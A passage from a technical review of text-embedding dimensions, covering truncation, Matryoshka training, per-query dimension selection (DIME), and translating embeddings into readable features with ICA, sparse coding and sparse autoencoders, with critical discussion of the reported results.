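A simpler explanation for the small losses is that a random half of the dimensions is a good sample of the whole. Suppose the coordinates of two embeddings behave like random draws centred on zero, with no dimension dominating. If their cosine similarity over all d dimensions is c, the similarity over m randomly chosen ones typically differs from it by about

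(1 − c²) √(1/m − 1/d).

For c = 0.7, halving a 768-dimensional embedding shifts the similarity by about 0.018. Passages whose similarities to the query differ by much more than that will usually stay in the same order. With 4,096 dimensions, removing 90 per cent produces a typical shift of only 0.024, which fits E5-Mistral's robustness. The formula doesn't explain why Contriever loses so much more than other encoders of the same size. But it shows that losses can be small even when the dimensions are neither useless nor strongly correlated.

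### Do some dimensions make results worse?

Takeshita and colleagues offer a different explanation. They removed one dimension at a time, measured the average score on 13 small search datasets and 12 classification datasets, and found many dimensions whose removal raised the score. They call these "degrading dimensions" and argue that removing dimensions at random lowers performance only a little because it takes out harmful dimensions along with helpful ones.

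| Encoder | Dimensions | Removal raises search score (%) | Removal raises classification score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 77 | 32 |
| Contriever | 768 | 65 | 52 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 30 | 42 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 65 | 47 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 30 | 47 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 27 | 36 |

Removing any single dimension has a tiny effect. For E5-large, the classification score stayed between about 0.7140 and 0.7146 whichever dimension was removed. In search, most effects were a few thousandths or less. The 13 search datasets have about 50 queries each, so if a single query's only relevant passage drops from first place to second, the average falls by about 0.0006. A handful of such changes would be enough to classify a dimension as harmful or helpful.

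Chance would also produce many degrading dimensions. If every dimension helped slightly on average, but its effect varied randomly from one set of queries to another, removing some dimensions would still raise the score on any particular test. Removing all of those together would probably raise that score further, even though none of them was harmful in general.

When Takeshita and colleagues removed only degrading dimensions, Sentence-T5's search score rose above its original level, and Contriever's fell more slowly than when they cut dimensions from the end of the embedding. Removing only helpful dimensions made scores drop quickly. But they don't report using separate data to choose the dimensions and to score the result. Without that separation, we can't tell whether the degrading dimensions are harmful in general or just happened to lower scores on those queries.

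They also checked whether the same dimensions were degrading across 13 search datasets. No dimension was degrading in all 13, but more than 20 per cent of MPNet's dimensions were degrading in five. This overlap could also be due to chance. If each dimension had an independent 40 per cent probability of being degrading in each dataset, about 22 per cent would be degrading in exactly five, and almost certainly none in all 13.

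The evidence for harmful dimensions is strongest in E5-Mistral, where 19 of them stood out clearly from the rest and 12 of those were also outliers. Testing whether the other encoders have harmful dimensions would require choosing dimensions on one set of queries and removing them on another.

### Halving the last hidden state of a language model

Takeshita and colleagues also removed half the dimensions of the last hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, just before the model predicts each token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems that the model solves step by step.

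| Model | Dimensions kept | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | All | 68.1 | 76.4 |
| Llama | Half (two versions) | 58.0, 58.6 | 0.9, 1.4 |
| Qwen | All | 71.8 | 76.6 |
| Qwen | Half (two versions) | 70.9, 70.9 | 4.5, 1.1 |

Llama kept about 85 per cent of its MMLU score but only 1 to 2 per cent of its GSM8K score. The MMLU figure somewhat overstates how much performance Llama kept, because guessing among four options would score 25 per cent. Llama kept about 77 per cent of the part of its score above that level.

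One likely reason for the difference is that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer. A multiple-choice question requires the model to rank four options once, while a worked solution may take 150 tokens, each depending on the ones before. If halving the hidden state caused a fatal mistake at 3 per cent of tokens, only about 1 per cent of such solutions (0.97¹⁵⁰) would avoid one.

The paper counts three of its six tasks as robust to halving, but the evidence is clear only for MMLU and doubtful for the other two. Every halved model scored exactly 50.07 on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. A model that never found an answer would get the same score, because 5,945 of the test's 11,873 questions (50.07 per cent) have no answer in the passage. The results for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, are identical to those for MMLU in every digit, presumably because of a copying error.

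### Training embeddings to be cut short

Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, prepares an embedding for truncation by applying the training loss to several shortened versions at once. EmbeddingGemma uses it, as do many other recent encoders. For training examples x with labels y, it minimises the average of

Σ c_m L(W_m f(x)₁:ₘ, y), summed over the chosen sizes m.

Here f(x)₁:ₘ is the first m dimensions of the embedding, W_m is a classifier for that size, L is the ordinary loss, and c_m is the weight given to size m. Search encoders can leave out the classifier and compare the shortened vectors directly. With sizes of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 768, the first 64 dimensions affect all five losses, while the last 256 affect only one. Training therefore favors putting the most widely useful information first.

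Ordinary embeddings also still work when truncated, so it is unclear how much Matryoshka training adds. In *To MRL or not to MRL*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2026) compared encoders with and without this training on 13 search and 11 classification tasks, truncating both kinds by cutting off the last dimensions. Among eight published encoders, those with Matryoshka training were generally no more robust to truncation. Among the four larger ones, with about 4 billion parameters, there was no difference at any length.

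Published encoders differ in many ways besides Matryoshka training, so the team also trained five pairs of smaller encoders, with Matryoshka losses as the only difference within each pair. The encoders trained without these losses usually did slightly better until about 80 per cent of the dimensions were removed, which would leave about 150 in a 768-dimensional embedding. Beyond that point, the advantage of Matryoshka training grew as more dimensions were removed.

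Matryoshka training changed how these encoders arranged information, since their early dimensions varied much more than their later ones. The benefit might be larger or smaller in a full-scale system, because the ten encoders were small and were trained only on a standard set of sentence pairs.

Average scores may also miss some of the benefit. Loganathan and colleagues measured how many of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours stay the same after the embeddings are shortened. In Nomic v1.5, an encoder with Matryoshka training, the first 256 of 768 dimensions preserved 71 per cent of neighbours. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which embeddings vary most, preserved only 53 per cent at the same size. With 64 dimensions, the figures were 47 and 42 per cent.

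### Some tasks need far fewer dimensions than others

How many dimensions can be removed depends heavily on the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, shortened the embeddings of several encoders, including some that take an instruction describing the task. The encoder gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification with only the first two of its 3,584 dimensions, slightly more than E5-large scored with all 1,024 of its dimensions (75.7). On clustering, which groups texts by topic, gte-Qwen2 lost only 0.8 points at 128 dimensions. On search, it lost 1.5 points at 512 dimensions and got steadily worse with fewer.

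The classification result is less surprising given that four of the five tasks have only two possible answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and a single direction can be enough to separate them. The test also trains a new classifier on the shortened vectors, and the classifier can adapt to whichever dimensions are left. Search, by contrast, compares the vectors directly and has to distinguish between thousands of passages.

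Instructions also change the embeddings. Tsukagoshi and Sasano embedded the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with different instructions and estimated the intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions needed to describe how the embeddings are arranged. For gte-Qwen2, it was about 22 with classification instructions, 11 with clustering instructions, and 32 to 38 with instructions for search or judging similarity. Classification and clustering instructions also produced much less evenly spread embeddings. This suggests that large differences in how evenly embeddings are spread may correlate with robustness to removing dimensions, even though the small differences between copies of BERT and T5 did not.

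Kisako, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2026), in *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, combined truncation with quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. The table gives the percentage of gte-Qwen2's original score that remained at three storage sizes, using the best combination of dimensions and bits for each. PCA here includes a random rotation, which spreads the variation evenly over the dimensions before quantization.

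| Storage kept | Method | Classification | Clustering | Search | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | First dimensions | 93.2 | 57.1 | 2.6 | 53.5 |
| 0.01% | PCA | 99.5 | 77.6 | 5.9 | 49.1 |
| 0.1% | First dimensions | 97.8 | 92.9 | 48.0 | 87.1 |
| 0.1% | PCA | 100.0 | 98.1 | 52.1 | 86.6 |
| 1% | First dimensions | 99.5 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.1 |
| 1% | PCA | 100.0 | 100.1 | 95.3 | 100.4 |

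An original embedding takes up 114,688 bits. After PCA, 8 bits (two 4-bit numbers) were enough to keep 99.5 per cent of the classification score, but search needed 1,024 bits to keep 95.3 per cent of its score. PCA's advantage was largest for classification and clustering at the smallest sizes. For search, the advantage had mostly disappeared once embeddings reached 1 per cent of their original size.

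Matryoshka training did not predict which encoders would keep the most search performance after compression. When simple truncation cut storage to 1 per cent, gte-Qwen2, which was not trained this way, kept 96 per cent of its search score, while Nomic, which was, kept 66 per cent. However, Nomic starts with only 768 dimensions, so 1 per cent of its storage is much less than 1 per cent of gte-Qwen2's.

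A stable average can also hide large changes for individual texts. When Loganathan and colleagues used PCA to reduce the encoder MiniLM from 384 to 256 dimensions, sentences kept only 72 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Sentences kept more of these neighbours when they were clearly closer than the next closest ones. On one dataset of scientific claims, search quality also fell more for queries in sparsely populated parts of the space than for other queries, but a second dataset showed no clear pattern.

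### Choosing different dimensions for each query

A dimension that is useless for most searches might be important for one of them. Dimension Importance Estimation (DIME), which Faggioli and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore chooses a new set for each query. It needs no retraining and no labels:

1. Search with the full query embedding q.
2. Take the embedding p of the top result, or the average of the top few.
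3. Score each dimension i by qᵢpᵢ, its contribution to the dot product of the two.
4. Keep the highest-scoring dimensions, such as the top 60 per cent, and search again.

Suppose the query embedding q is (0.6, 0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and the top result's embedding p is (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5). Multiplying them dimension by dimension gives scores of 0.42, 0.05, −0.12 and 0.15, so the top-scoring half is the first and fourth dimensions. The third has a larger absolute value in the query than the fourth, but its score is negative because it has the opposite sign in the top result.

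In *Unveiling DIME*, Campagnano, Mallia and Silvestri (2025) repeated the original experiments with three encoders and added four newer ones. The table shows how much nDCG@10 changed when they kept 60 per cent of the dimensions and used only the top result. The four test collections come from the TREC evaluations, long a standard test of search engines.

| Encoder | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | Deep Learning Hard | Robust 2004 |
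|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −0.005 | −0.032 | +0.005 | −0.015 |
| Contriever | +0.012 | +0.030 | +0.011 | +0.029 |
| TAS-B | +0.016 | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| bge-m3 | +0.031 | +0.034 | +0.030 | +0.020 |
| mxbai | +0.028 | +0.007 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Multilingual E5-large | +0.025 | +0.021 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| arctic-v2 | +0.012 | +0.013 | +0.025 | +0.034 |

Six of the seven encoders improved on every collection, by an average of about 0.02. ANCE mostly got worse, and with only a fifth of its dimensions, its score on the 2019 collection fell from 0.643 to 0.082. The replication's scores were close to the original figures, except on Robust 2004, where they were lower.

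The gains don't extend reliably to other kinds of search, although Campagnano and colleagues conclude that the benefits generalise. They also tested TAS-B and arctic-v2 on BEIR, a benchmark that covers subjects from finance to fact-checking. With the same settings as in the table, both models got worse on DBpedia, FEVER, FiQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and arctic-v2 also got worse on Climate-FEVER. Both improved on ArguAna and NFCorpus. The largest losses, about 0.03 to 0.04, were as big as the largest gains on the TREC collections.

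HotpotQA may illustrate one reason, because its questions require combining facts from two documents, and the dimensions that match the first document may be the wrong ones for finding the second.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing dimensions rather than from using the top result as a clue to what the user wants. Search engines have long used top results as clues, for example by moving the query's embedding towards them. Comparing DIME with that older method would show whether removing dimensions adds anything.

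The same question applies even more to a version of DIME that replaces the top result with an answer written by a language model. With an answer from GPT-4, Contriever's score on the 2019 collection rose from 0.674 to 0.751. But GPT-4's answer draws on a lot of information that isn't in the query, so the improvement can't all be evidence about the dimensions.

### The best possible choice

Pasin, Faggioli and colleagues, in *When Reducing Representations Improves Performance*, estimated how much they could improve performance by using the correct answers to choose dimensions. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 100 random sets of dimensions, combines the most successful ones, makes small random changes, and repeats. These are the nDCG@10 results for Contriever on each collection.

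| How they chose the dimensions | Number kept | 2019 | 2020 | Robust 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dimensions | 768 | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.465 |
| Separately for each query, using its answers | 55–58 | 0.964 | 0.972 | 0.960 |
| One set per collection, using its answers | 367–439 | 0.793 | 0.770 | 0.528 |
| One set for all collections, using only the 2019 answers | 668 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.462 |

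With about 55 dimensions chosen for each query, the ranking was almost perfect. Pasin and colleagues conclude that the other 92 per cent of dimensions are irrelevant or harmful for that query. But the algorithm had about 10²³¹ possible sets to choose from and could test up to 50,000 of them against the correct answers for a single query. It might therefore find a set that ranks almost any chosen passages first. Repeating the search with randomly chosen passages labelled as correct would show how much of the result reflects the meaning of the dimensions.

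Only the last row shows results on new queries, and there the gain disappears. The other two encoders gave similar results, except that the score for one of them, Dragon, rose from 0.718 to 0.735 on the 2020 collection, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Robust 2004, all three encoders scored slightly lower than they did with all their dimensions.

This test could have been more demanding. For the last row, Pasin and colleagues switched from optimising the ranking itself to optimising the gap between the average dot products of relevant and irrelevant passages. They also removed only about 13 per cent of the dimensions, and removing that many at random would do little harm. The result doesn't rule out a fixed set that works better than the full embedding, but it counts against the idea that large numbers of dimensions are harmful in general, because the search could drop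 any dimension that narrowed the gap and still kept 87 per cent of them.

### What choosing dimensions gains over random removal or PCA

Someone who only wants smaller embeddings has little reason to work out which dimensions matter. The table shows how much of their original score the six encoders in the 2025 study kept after losing half their dimensions, either at random or through PCA.

| Encoder | Search, random (%) | Search, PCA (%) | Classification, random (%) | Classification, PCA (%) |
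|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 | 97.7 | 99.8 |
| E5-Mistral | 99.6 | 100.6 | 98.2 | 100.4 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 | 97.8 | 99.9 |

PCA recovered most of the small loss in ten of the twelve cases, so choosing dimensions carefully could add almost nothing there. PCA did worse than random removal for Contriever and E5-large on search. Takeshita and colleagues fitted PCA to 20,000 short sentences from a dataset about logical inference, and the directions in which those sentences vary most may not be the ones that distinguish passages in a search collection.

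Choosing which dimensions to keep matters more when the aim is to improve on the full embedding, but it helps only in particular circumstances. DIME raises scores by about 0.02 on some collections and lowers them by as much on others. Cao's weights for negation helped much less when the wording changed. Removing E5-Mistral's outliers seems to improve its search results, but those outliers are a fault of that one encoder. None of these methods requires knowing what any dimension means, and embeddings designed to be readable also lose some performance.

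The success of random removal also does not show that the removed dimensions held no information. A probe might well find the same grammatical property in either half of a vector. In BERT, for example, 25 arbitrary dimensions were enough to predict tense fairly well.

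## Can existing embeddings be translated into readable dimensions?

Since a single dimension usually responds to a mixture of things, some researchers leave the embedding model unchanged and convert its output to coordinates that are easier to interpret. The simplest method, independent component analysis (ICA), rotates the axes. Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders convert each vector into a much longer one that is mostly zeros. Researchers still apply the methods and standard test from early work on word vectors to the embeddings behind search engines, though the early work itself is now mostly of historical interest.

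### The word intrusion test

To test whether people can interpret a dimension, an experimenter ranks the vocabulary by its values in that dimension, takes the top four words, and adds an intruder that ranks high in some other dimension but usually low in this one. A judge sees the five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. A judge who guesses at random will be right 20 per cent of the time. A high score shows that people can recognise what a dimension's top words have in common, but it doesn't show what a middling value means.

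The test is laborious because people have to judge every dimension separately. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, proposed an automatic alternative. They sorted 6,559 words into 110 categories, such as cooking and geography, and measured how much the distribution of each category's words along a dimension differs from that of the rest of the vocabulary. This saves labour but can only find meanings covered by those categories.

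### Rotating to independent components

Engineers first used ICA to separate mixed signals, such as the voices of several people recorded in one room. A sum of many independent signals resembles a bell curve more than the separate signals do, so ICA searches for directions along which the values resemble a bell curve as little as possible. Before the search, it centres the data and transforms it so that every dimension has the same variance and no two are correlated. It then only has to find a rotation.

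For the four words in the first section, the values in each dimension were all 1 or −1 before the rotation, which gives a kurtosis of 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the values were 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, which gives a kurtosis of 2, closer to the bell curve's 3. ICA would therefore recover the original "living" and "large" axes, but it could not name them or determine which end of each axis is which.

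Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, applied ICA to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors. For about 70 per cent of the components, the words with their strongest value in that component lay mostly at one end of it. Many components had a clear theme, and multiplying each word's values in two of them gave high scores to words that fit both themes. In vectors trained on fiction, the top words for "sound" times "animals" included "growl", "barking" and "purr".

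Three people then took the intrusion test on both ends of all 512 dimensions. They found the intruder 31 per cent of the time with the original dimensions and 42 per cent with the ICA components. If judges always succeed with a readable list and guess otherwise, about 14 per cent of the original lists and 27 per cent of the ICA lists were readable. Most ICA components seem to be readable at only one end, so about half of the components would have a readable end.

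Musil and Mareček expect ICA not to change how well the vectors work in other tasks, because a linear classifier can undo both the rescaling and the rotation. But ICA can't produce more components than the embedding has dimensions. Şenel and colleagues cite a result that, by one automatic measure, rotation only redistributes interpretability among the dimensions without changing the total. They add that such measures use only the embeddings and may not match human judgement, and the judges in the ICA study did notice a difference.

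### Sparse coding of word vectors

Faruqui and colleagues allowed more dimensions than the original vectors had. Their method looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are directions in the original space, and a sparse vector aᵢ for each word's original vector xᵢ. It minimises

Σ‖xᵢ − Daᵢ‖² + λ Σ‖aᵢ‖₁ + τ‖D‖².

The first term measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds the original vectors. The second adds up the absolute values in the sparse vectors, which pushes most of them to zero. The third keeps the values in the dictionary small, because otherwise shrinking every aᵢ and enlarging D to match would reduce the second penalty.

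For GloVe, this turned each word's 300 numbers into 3,000, of which 91 per cent were zero, so a typical word still had about 270 active dimensions, nearly as many as before. The new vectors raised the average score on seven tasks from 76.2 to 79.4. Some of that gain may come from their length, since a linear classifier had ten times as many features to use, and scores rose with length up to 3,000 dimensions.

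*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) instead uses a neural network to turn each word's 300 numbers into 1,000, each between 0 and 1. Training penalizes a dimension if its average value over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. It also adds a penalty of z(1 − z) for each value z. This penalty is zero when z is 0 or 1 and largest when z is 0.5, so values tend to end up close to 0 or 1.

The table shows how often people found the intruder. Three judges saw each list in every study.

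| Original vectors | Translation | Dimensions tested | Original (%) | Translated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | ICA | 512, both ends | 31 | 42 |
| Four kinds | Sparse coding | 100 with high variance | 57 | 71 |
| GloVe | Sparse coding | 300 | 23 | 28 |
| GloVe | SPINE | 300 | 23 | 68 |
| word2vec | Sparse coding | 300 | 26 | 42 |
| word2vec | SPINE | 300 | 26 | 75 |

Faruqui and colleagues' method scored 71 per cent in their own study but only 28 and 42 per cent in the SPINE study by Subramanian and colleagues. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each of four kinds of vector, whereas Subramanian and colleagues sampled the sparse dimensions at random. High-variance dimensions may be easier to read, as the original vectors' score of 57 per cent in the first study suggests.

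SPINE's lead over sparse coding is probably also somewhat inflated. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings to maximise an automatic measure of how well a dimension's top words go together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. Faruqui and colleagues chose their sparse coding settings to do well on a word similarity task.

Making the vectors more readable had a modest, uneven effect on performance. SPINE vectors outperformed the original GloVe vectors on six of seven tasks, but outperformed the original word2vec vectors on only three. In both cases, cosine similarities between SPINE vectors matched human similarity ratings less well than those between the original vectors. With 2,000 or more dimensions, SPINE vectors were even more readable but performed much worse on the tasks.

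### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which became popular because of the superposition hypothesis, although some researchers now dispute that hypothesis for MLP neurons. An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding x into a long list z of feature values, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b.

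TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b is a starting point that is the same for every embedding. Training adjusts both matrices and the b terms to reduce the loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the embedding and its reconstruction. Older SAEs have no TopK step and instead add a penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the loss, as in sparse coding. With TopK, the researcher sets the number of active features directly by choosing k.

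Suppose an embedding has three dimensions, the SAE has four features, k is 2 and the b terms are zero. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as many SAEs do at the start of training. A question about living with kidney stones has the embedding x = (2, 1, 0.5).

| Feature | Direction | Dot product with x | Value after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stones | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
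| Quality of life | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| Surgery | (0.6, 0, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Pandemics | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0 |

The decoder adds the two active features, 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0.6, 0.8), and gets (2, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting this from the embedding leaves (0, 0.4, −0.3), so the squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25, about 5 per cent of the embedding's squared length. A person would read the embedding as "kidney stones, 2; quality of life, 1", which leaves out whatever the remainder contributes.

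SAE features come without names, unlike the dimensions of an embedding built from answers to yes/no questions. To name a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what the texts have in common.

### What the translation costs in search

In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) trained SAEs on 768-dimensional embeddings from SimLM, a search encoder. The embeddings came from about 8.8 million passages and half a million queries in MS MARCO, a large search dataset. Each SAE had 32 times as many features as the embeddings had dimensions, and between 32 and 128 of them were active for an average text.

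They then replaced the original embeddings with the reconstructions and ran the searches again. They measured the results with MRR@10, which scores a query 1/r if the first relevant passage appears at rank r, and 0 if it appears below tenth place. They also adapted the intrusion test to passages. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages that activated a feature most strongly and one that didn't activate it, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 10 per cent of the time.

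| Embedding | Reconstruction error (%) | MRR@10 | Intruder found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.411 | 46 |
| 32 active features | 19 | 0.328 | 86 |
| 48 active features | 16 | 0.338 | 83 |
| 64 active features | 15 | 0.347 | 81 |
| 128 active features | 11 | 0.371 | 76 |

The reconstruction error is measured relative to the error from always guessing the average embedding. With fewer active features, each one was easier to interpret, but the search results got worse. Even with 128 active features, the search results kept only 90 per cent of the original MRR@10. With 32, two other encoders kept 71 to 80 per cent of their nDCG@10 on the TREC test collections, compared with 83 to 84 per cent for SimLM.

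The original dimensions did much better than chance in this test. Passages that share a high value in one SimLM dimension evidently have something in common, though much less than passages that share an SAE feature.

### Using features as search terms

A sparse vector looks much like a list of keywords, so a traditional search engine can index it. BM25, the classic method for ranking by keywords, gives a document credit for each term it shares with the query. The credit grows with the term's frequency in the document, but more and more slowly, and BM25 multiplies it by a weight for rarity:

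log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of documents and n is the number containing the term. In a collection of a million documents, a term found in 100 of them has a weight of about 9.2, and one found in half of them has a weight of 0.

Park and colleagues treated SAE features as terms and used a similar formula. The rarity weight mattered because some features respond to almost everything. For a passage about prices in the 1960s, the weighting reduced the value of the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" from 4.94 to 0.00. With 128 active features, the method reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, compared with 0.183 for BM25 on ordinary words and 0.411 for SimLM itself. The index took up 1.27 gigabytes instead of 26.

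Features can also match texts that share no important words. One query asked about the "womb", while the right passage used "uterus". BM25 missed the passage, but the features for pregnancy and for the anatomy of the uterus were active in both texts.

The test somewhat favoured the method, because the SAE's training data included the collection it later searched. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, avoided this by training SAEs on general web text, without information about which documents answer which queries. They also used the final hidden state of every token instead of the pooled text embedding. Each token activates 16 of 32,768 features. Latent Terms adds up each feature's values over all the tokens in a text, takes the square root of each sum, and ranks documents with BM25.

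The table shows the average nDCG@10 on the 15 datasets of the BEIR benchmark.

| Model | Its own scoring method | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, not trained for search | – | 0.245 |

BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419. The BERT result shows that the SAE and BM25 are not enough by themselves and that much of the useful structure comes from training the encoder for search.

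Clavié and colleagues conclude that search encoders contain more information than their usual scoring reveals. The gains from Latent Terms may come from keeping information about each token rather than from translating it into features. Contriever and Nomic normally compress a document into one vector, which Latent Terms avoids. GTE-ModernColBERT already compares token vectors directly, and translating them into features lowered its score.

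The same explanation fits the results on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to expose the weaknesses of single-vector search. In its top 20 results, Contriever found 2.7 per cent of the relevant documents on its own and 51 per cent with Latent Terms. BM25 on ordinary words found 95 per cent.

The features are somewhat like words in that a few are very common and most are rare, which is the pattern BM25 was built for. About a third of Nomic's features respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". About a tenth respond to a narrow idea, such as buying, whether the text contains "buy", "bought" or "purchase". The rest cover broad topics such as archaeology.

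### Explaining why a document matched

An SAE can also explain a search result by listing the features active in both the query and the document. *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that such lists are often too vague, because a document's main point or likely use may not stand out in its embedding. For example, for a query about Marx's account of profit, an ordinary SAE matched a passage on surplus value through features described as "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts".

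Xetrieval adds three small networks called Feature Elicitors. Each takes the document's embedding and predicts the embedding of a different text about the document: a summary, a statement of its purpose, or a set of questions and answers. A language model wrote these texts for the training data. The explanation includes any feature that is active in the query and in either the original document embedding or one of the three predictions. For the Marx passage, the explanation listed "Capitalist employment and wage labor", "Surplus value and capitalist profit" and "Prices, wages, and income distribution".

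Cai and colleagues tested whether these features affect the match by removing the features' directions from the original document embedding and measuring its cosine similarity with the query again. On all seven datasets, similarity fell more on average than when they removed the same number of features chosen by an ordinary SAE. Keeping only the directions being tested raised the similarity.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A feature that is active in the query tends to point towards the query's embedding, so removing it from the document should lower the document's similarity to the query even if the feature's description is wrong. The comparison also favours Xetrieval because it used Xetrieval's strongest shared features, taking as many as the ordinary SAE had found.

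In a separate, more convincing test, Cai and colleagues used 30 per cent of the queries to choose features associated with relevant documents, then weakened those features and searched with the other 70 per cent. Search quality fell on most datasets. Splitting the queries avoids a problem that *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) criticises in an earlier study, which used the same relevant documents to choose the features and to score the result.

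The Feature Elicitors also improved search. Including the query's similarity to the three predicted embeddings in the relevance score raised average nDCG@10 for all six encoders tested (from 61.5 to 64.2 for E5-large). But this scoring method doesn't use the SAE, so the gain comes from the extra predictions rather than from readable features.

Bouchacourt and Brison trained SAEs for medical search to reconstruct embeddings and also to give queries feature values similar to those of their relevant documents. On the dataset used for training, the encoder BGE scored 53.1 with its original embeddings. A version with the same extra training but no sparsity scored 61.9, and the SAEs with 128 or 256 active features kept at least 94 per cent of that. The improvement therefore comes from the extra training, and sparsity slightly lowers the score. SAEs that weren't trained to match queries with relevant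 documents did much worse.

Their features can show why a search failed. One query was about how often newborns taking retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A, need laboratory tests. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd. Another passage, which mentioned laboratory monitoring more explicitly, matched the query better on the features for laboratories and surveillance, but its "infant health" feature was zero.

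### Would another training run find the same features?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) start training from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

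*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 SAEs on the hidden states of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The two studies differ in model, type of vector and number of features, so the gap between 30 and 75 per cent can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

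The unstable features also mattered less. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones, and more often responded to fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

Individual unstable features did not reappear across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the space each time. Two runs may produce the same plane but represent it with different pairs of directions, which is the problem of arbitrary axes on a smaller scale.

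Neither study used text embeddings, where feature stability may differ. ICA components also vary between runs, but less. Musil and Mareček found that a large share of the components from one run each had a single close match in another.

### Who writes and checks the descriptions?

In the search studies, a language model writes most of the feature descriptions, based on the examples that activate each feature most strongly. Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini read up to 30 passages and summarise their common theme in at most eight words. Some descriptions include details that a reader looking for an explanation of a match might not expect. The query "when does the fall start" activated a feature described as "Seasonal identity and feminine name trends", perhaps because "Autumn" and "Summer" are also names.

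Language models often check the descriptions too. In *Xetrieval*, Qwen3-32B wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate that feature. If the model makes the same mistake about a topic both times, a wrong description can still score well.

Model judges may also exaggerate the benefit of a translation. In Musil and Mareček's experiment, people found 11 percentage points more intruders with ICA than with the original dimensions. GPT-4 found 25 points more, scoring 51 per cent with ICA and 27 per cent with the original dimensions. GPT-4's larger gain is a reason for caution about the gap between 46 and 86 per cent in the passage test, which had no human judges.

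A plausible description of a feature doesn't prove that the model learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs on transformers with random weights still produced features that language models could describe convincingly. Cai and colleagues compared their trained SAEs with an untrained one, whose descriptions predicted activations less well. This comparison tests whether training the SAE helps, but not whether the features depend on what the encoder learned.

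### Do the features belong to the embedding or to the translation?

Some of the structure must come from the embedding. Latent Terms applied the same procedure to BERT and Contriever, and the features from Contriever were almost twice as good for search. The stable features in GPT-2 also reappeared regardless of the starting weights.

Much of the rest depends on the researcher's choices, such as how many features there are, how many can be active and what else the training rewards. Bouchacourt and Brison's features are useful for search partly because training with relevance labels changed them, so they describe the new search system better than the original encoder. In the Marx example, the features for surplus value and for prices and wages were active in the predicted embeddings but not in the passage's own. The Feature Elicitors compute these predictions from the original embedding, but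 may add what texts on such a subject usually contain.

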